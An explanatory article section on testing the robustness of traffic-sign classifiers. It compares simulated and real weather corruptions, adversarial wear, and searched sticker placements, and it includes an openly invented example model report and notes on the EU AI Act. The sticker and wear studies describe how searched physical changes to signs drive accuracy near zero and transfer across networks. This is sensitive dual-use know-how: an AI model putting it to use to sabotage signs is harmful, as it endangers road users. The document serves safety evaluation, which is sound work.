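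*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) reports a large check of weather and light. The check is indirect because it uses a related task, segmentation, in which models label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The researchers trained the models on ordinary street scenes, then measured each one's scores on 15 simulated corruptions of medium strength and on real pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. A correlation of 1 between the simulated and real scores would mean that the simulated scores predict the real ones perfectly, and 0 that they don't help at all.

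| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that simulated corruptions can reliably replace real pictures for comparing models. The other rows show that this conclusion is too strong, as the team partly acknowledges. A correlation of 0.35 means that results in simulated fog account for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. Simulated frost predicts the results in real fog much better than simulated fog does, which suggests that some of the correlation arises because better models do better at everything.

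The lowest score on any of the 15 corruptions predicted real performance slightly better than the average score did. This is some evidence for worst-case measures, although this one uses the lowest of 15 averages rather than the worst change for each image. A correlation also helps only with ranking models. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in real fog than in simulated fog, the correlation would be perfect, but every simulated score would be 20 points too high.

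#### Wear on traffic signs

For worn signs, we can compare a worst case found by search with real damage. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a program on 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones to add realistic fading, cracks and dirt to a clean sign. Their search for damage that causes an error starts with a random style of damage and tries 30 variations of it. If none causes an error, it keeps the most harmful one and repeats the process with larger changes, for up to 15 rounds.

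Under this search, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 4.6% on one set of signs and from 99.6% to 1.3% on another. A classifier without special training scored 90.1% on photographs of signs with real damage. The low scores are therefore very poor forecasts of accuracy on such signs, although the 90.1% is consistent with them as lower bounds.

The gap is so large partly because Irshad and colleagues chose the maximum strength of damage so that the search would succeed on about 98% of the test images. They also asked 32 people to rate how natural the pictures looked. The simulated damage averaged 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for real signs. But damage that looks natural can still be extremely rare, and the ratings don't show whether people can still read the sign.

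The search was more useful for training. A classifier trained partly on the harmful simulated damage scored 95.4% on signs with real damage, 5.3 points higher than with ordinary training and with less than half the errors. Training on general corruptions such as blur and noise gave 93.4%. This two-point difference may be chance unless the set of real signs was large. With 500 signs, for example, it would be within the margin of error, but the 5.3-point gain would not.

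### Random and deliberately placed stickers

In the 2021 traffic-sign study, classification failed on most images for at least one position, size and orientation of a single sticker. That result doesn't show how harmful an ordinary sticker is. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues measured this in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (2022), a study from Volkswagen, its software company CARIAD and the Technical University of Munich. They trained 11 networks on GTSRB and added pictures of ordinary stickers to five kinds of sign, matching each sticker's brightness, contrast and blur to the photograph.

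The random test placed up to five stickers anywhere on the sign and repeated this 100 times. The stickers covered up to 20% of the sign but caused no significant drop in accuracy. The most effective search tried every sticker in the collection at 100 random positions, kept the one that increased the network's error most, and then added the next sticker the same way. Both used the same collection of stickers, so the difference in results comes from choosing which stickers to use and where to put them.

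They also put the searched stickers on real signs and filmed the signs with a phone on a car's dashboard while driving towards each one from 50 metres away. The table gives the share of video frames the classifiers got right. The "printed pattern" is an attack from earlier research that uses a conspicuous design meant to make the network misclassify what it is shown, wherever the design is placed.

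| Sign | Clean | Searched stickers | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 97.9% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Give way | 100% | 2.6% | 99.4% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No entry | 99.6% | 5.2% | 100% |
| Children crossing | 100% | 0.7% | 99.4% |

The sticker placements found by searching in simulation also worked in reality, while the printed pattern had almost no effect. Bayzidi and colleagues' explanation is that the stickers hid the parts that distinguish one sign from another, such as the 3 in 30. The stop sign has a unique shape and a whole word on it, so a few stickers can't hide everything that identifies it.

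A 30 sign without a visible 3 is ambiguous for a driver too, so the figure for that sign is low partly because the family changes the correct label. This applies less to the give-way sign, which people can recognise from its shape alone.

The evidence that random stickers are harmless comes only from simulation, since the researchers didn't film them on the road. They also tested only two or three of the networks on each real sign. Those networks classified the stop sign correctly in every frame, but this 100% score comes from a few drives and doesn't rule out that some sticker could cause an error.

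An attacker may not need access to the network inside the car. Bayzidi and colleagues applied the placements found for one network to all 11 networks, and those found for ResNet-18 reduced the average accuracy to about 30%.

### Which figure to use for which decision

A carmaker worried about sabotage needs the worst-case score for changes that someone could make to a real sign. An attacker with a copy of the network can test thousands of changes in advance and use only one that works. If one change in 10,000 causes an error, a random search will take about 10,000 tries on average to find such a change. At 170 pictures per second, that takes about a minute, so a low error rate offers little protection against such an attacker.

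Someone planning for ordinary traffic needs to know both the failing share and the number of exposures. Even a failing share of 1 in 10,000 causes 100 errors in a million exposures. At that rate, a car that passes 50 signs a day would misread one about every 200 days, and a fleet of 100,000 such cars would misread 500 signs a day.

The same number of errors can come from very different problems. Suppose 10,000 signs are each passed 100 times, and 100 of those million exposures result in errors. The errors could come from 100 signs that were each misread once, or from one damaged sign that was misread on every pass. A researcher on the wear study told Automotive Testing Technology International that natural damage can last until someone repairs or replaces the object. If one worn sign causes all 100 errors, replacing it removes them all, so a list of failures by location is more useful here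 than any average.

#### Frames are not separate exposures

A car's camera records each sign in many video frames. At 16 frames per second, a sign that is first readable from 50 metres away appears in about 58 frames at 50 km/h and 24 at 120 km/h. These frames show the same sign in the same light, with the same dirt on the lens. If the sign is too faded to read in one frame, it is probably too faded in the next, so for most purposes the frames count as one exposure.

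A majority vote over several frames helps less when errors repeat from frame to frame. With an error rate of 1% per frame, a vote over five frames would be wrong about once in 100,000 cases if the errors were independent, but once in 100 if all five frames always failed together.

Real video is somewhere in between. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a sign-recognition system running on a small computer designed for vehicles. The system keeps the last five labels for each sign, takes the most common one, and changes an established label only on strong evidence against it. This raised accuracy by 10.58 points compared with judging every frame separately. Many errors must therefore last only a few frames, for example because of motion blur.

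Mishra and colleagues also found that three existing systems lost 20 to 30 points when tested on video instead of still pictures. Their score for this comparison covers finding the sign in the scene as well as naming it, so the loss can't be attributed to the classifier alone. But it is a reason not to use a still-picture score, whether R or A, to predict how a whole system will perform in a moving car.

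The number of useful frames also depends on the conditions. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes good results at night and in bad weather partly to slower driving, which gives the system more frames of each sign. Rain can therefore make a sign harder to read in each frame while also giving the system more frames of it. A test on single rainy pictures measures only the first effect.

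When testers use video, they should calculate intervals from the number of different signs, not the number of frames. They should also keep all frames of a scene together in either the training or the test data, as Alagarswamy and colleagues recommend. Otherwise the classifier may be tested on frames almost identical to ones it trained on.

### A model report for one classifier

All figures in the following report are invented. It describes a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign, tested on 4,000 pictures, each of a different sign so that the pictures are independent. The classifier labels 3,920 of the unchanged pictures correctly, a clean accuracy of 98.0%.

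Each family contains the one above it, and each added change can be zero:

| Transformation family | R, 2,000 draws | R, 4,000 draws | 95% interval | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 5° | 97.0% | 97.0% | ±0.5 | 95.1% |
| Rotation up to 15° | 93.5% | 93.5% | ±0.8 | 88.0% |
| The same, with brightness changes up to ±60 | 84.0% | 83.8% | ±1.2 | none |
| The same, with blur and uneven light | 61.0% | 57.2% | ±1.5 | none |

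(The intervals are for 4,000 draws and cover only the choice of test images, not failures that the search missed.)

| Other entries | |
|---|---|
| Search | Random draws for each image, plus the unchanged picture and all failures from smaller families |
| Label check | Two people looked at 200 failing pictures from each family and couldn't read 0, 0, 3 and 31 of them |
| Average-case accuracy | A = 99.2% ± 0.3, from one draw per image in the largest family |
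| Distribution for A | Settings measured in 20,000 daylight photographs, April to September |
| Discarded pictures | None |
| Not tested | Rain, snow, fog, night, stickers, wear, dirty lenses, video, signs outside Germany |

The certified score for the smallest family, 95.1%, supports a guarantee. Multiplying it by the clean accuracy gives 93.2% of all test images, with an interval of 0.8 points. For German signs like those tested, the classifier should therefore be right at least 92% of the time if the only change is a rotation of up to 5 degrees.

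The report doesn't support a guarantee for the largest family. Doubling the number of draws lowered R by 3.8 points, so the search was still finding new failures. People also couldn't read roughly 15% of the failing pictures they checked, so the blur or the uneven light is probably too strong. The tester should reduce it before running the test again.

The average-case figure gives a more useful forecast for summer days. The classifier should make about 28,000 errors per million signs, assuming the changes don't correct any existing errors. About 20,000 of these would be on signs it misreads even without any change, so here the developers would gain more from improving clean accuracy than from raising R. The forecast depends on the photographs matching the conditions of use, and Scher and Trügler point out that the changes a classifier meets after deployment may differ from the ones a tester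 has modelled. A would need to be measured again for November.

The report lists several families instead of one overall score because which classifier does best can depend on how strong the change is. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that rankings of image classifiers changed across seven levels of contrast, which a single average would have hidden.

### Standards and the EU AI Act

Current rules require robustness in general terms and leave the choice of family and threshold to the manufacturer. In a June 2023 talk, von Twickel listed the main vehicle standards, such as ISO 26262 on functional safety, as largely lacking requirements specific to AI. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on assessing the robustness of neural networks, was already available but didn't prescribe particular methods. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI safety in road vehicles.

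The EU AI Act, still a draft at the time of the talk, is now law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The article sets no minimum percentage. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

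The Act doesn't apply most of these duties directly to cars, but it requires the EU to take the duties into account when it writes new rules for approving vehicles. A carmaker therefore can't use Article 15 to decide whether a score of 78.7% in simulated rain is good enough.
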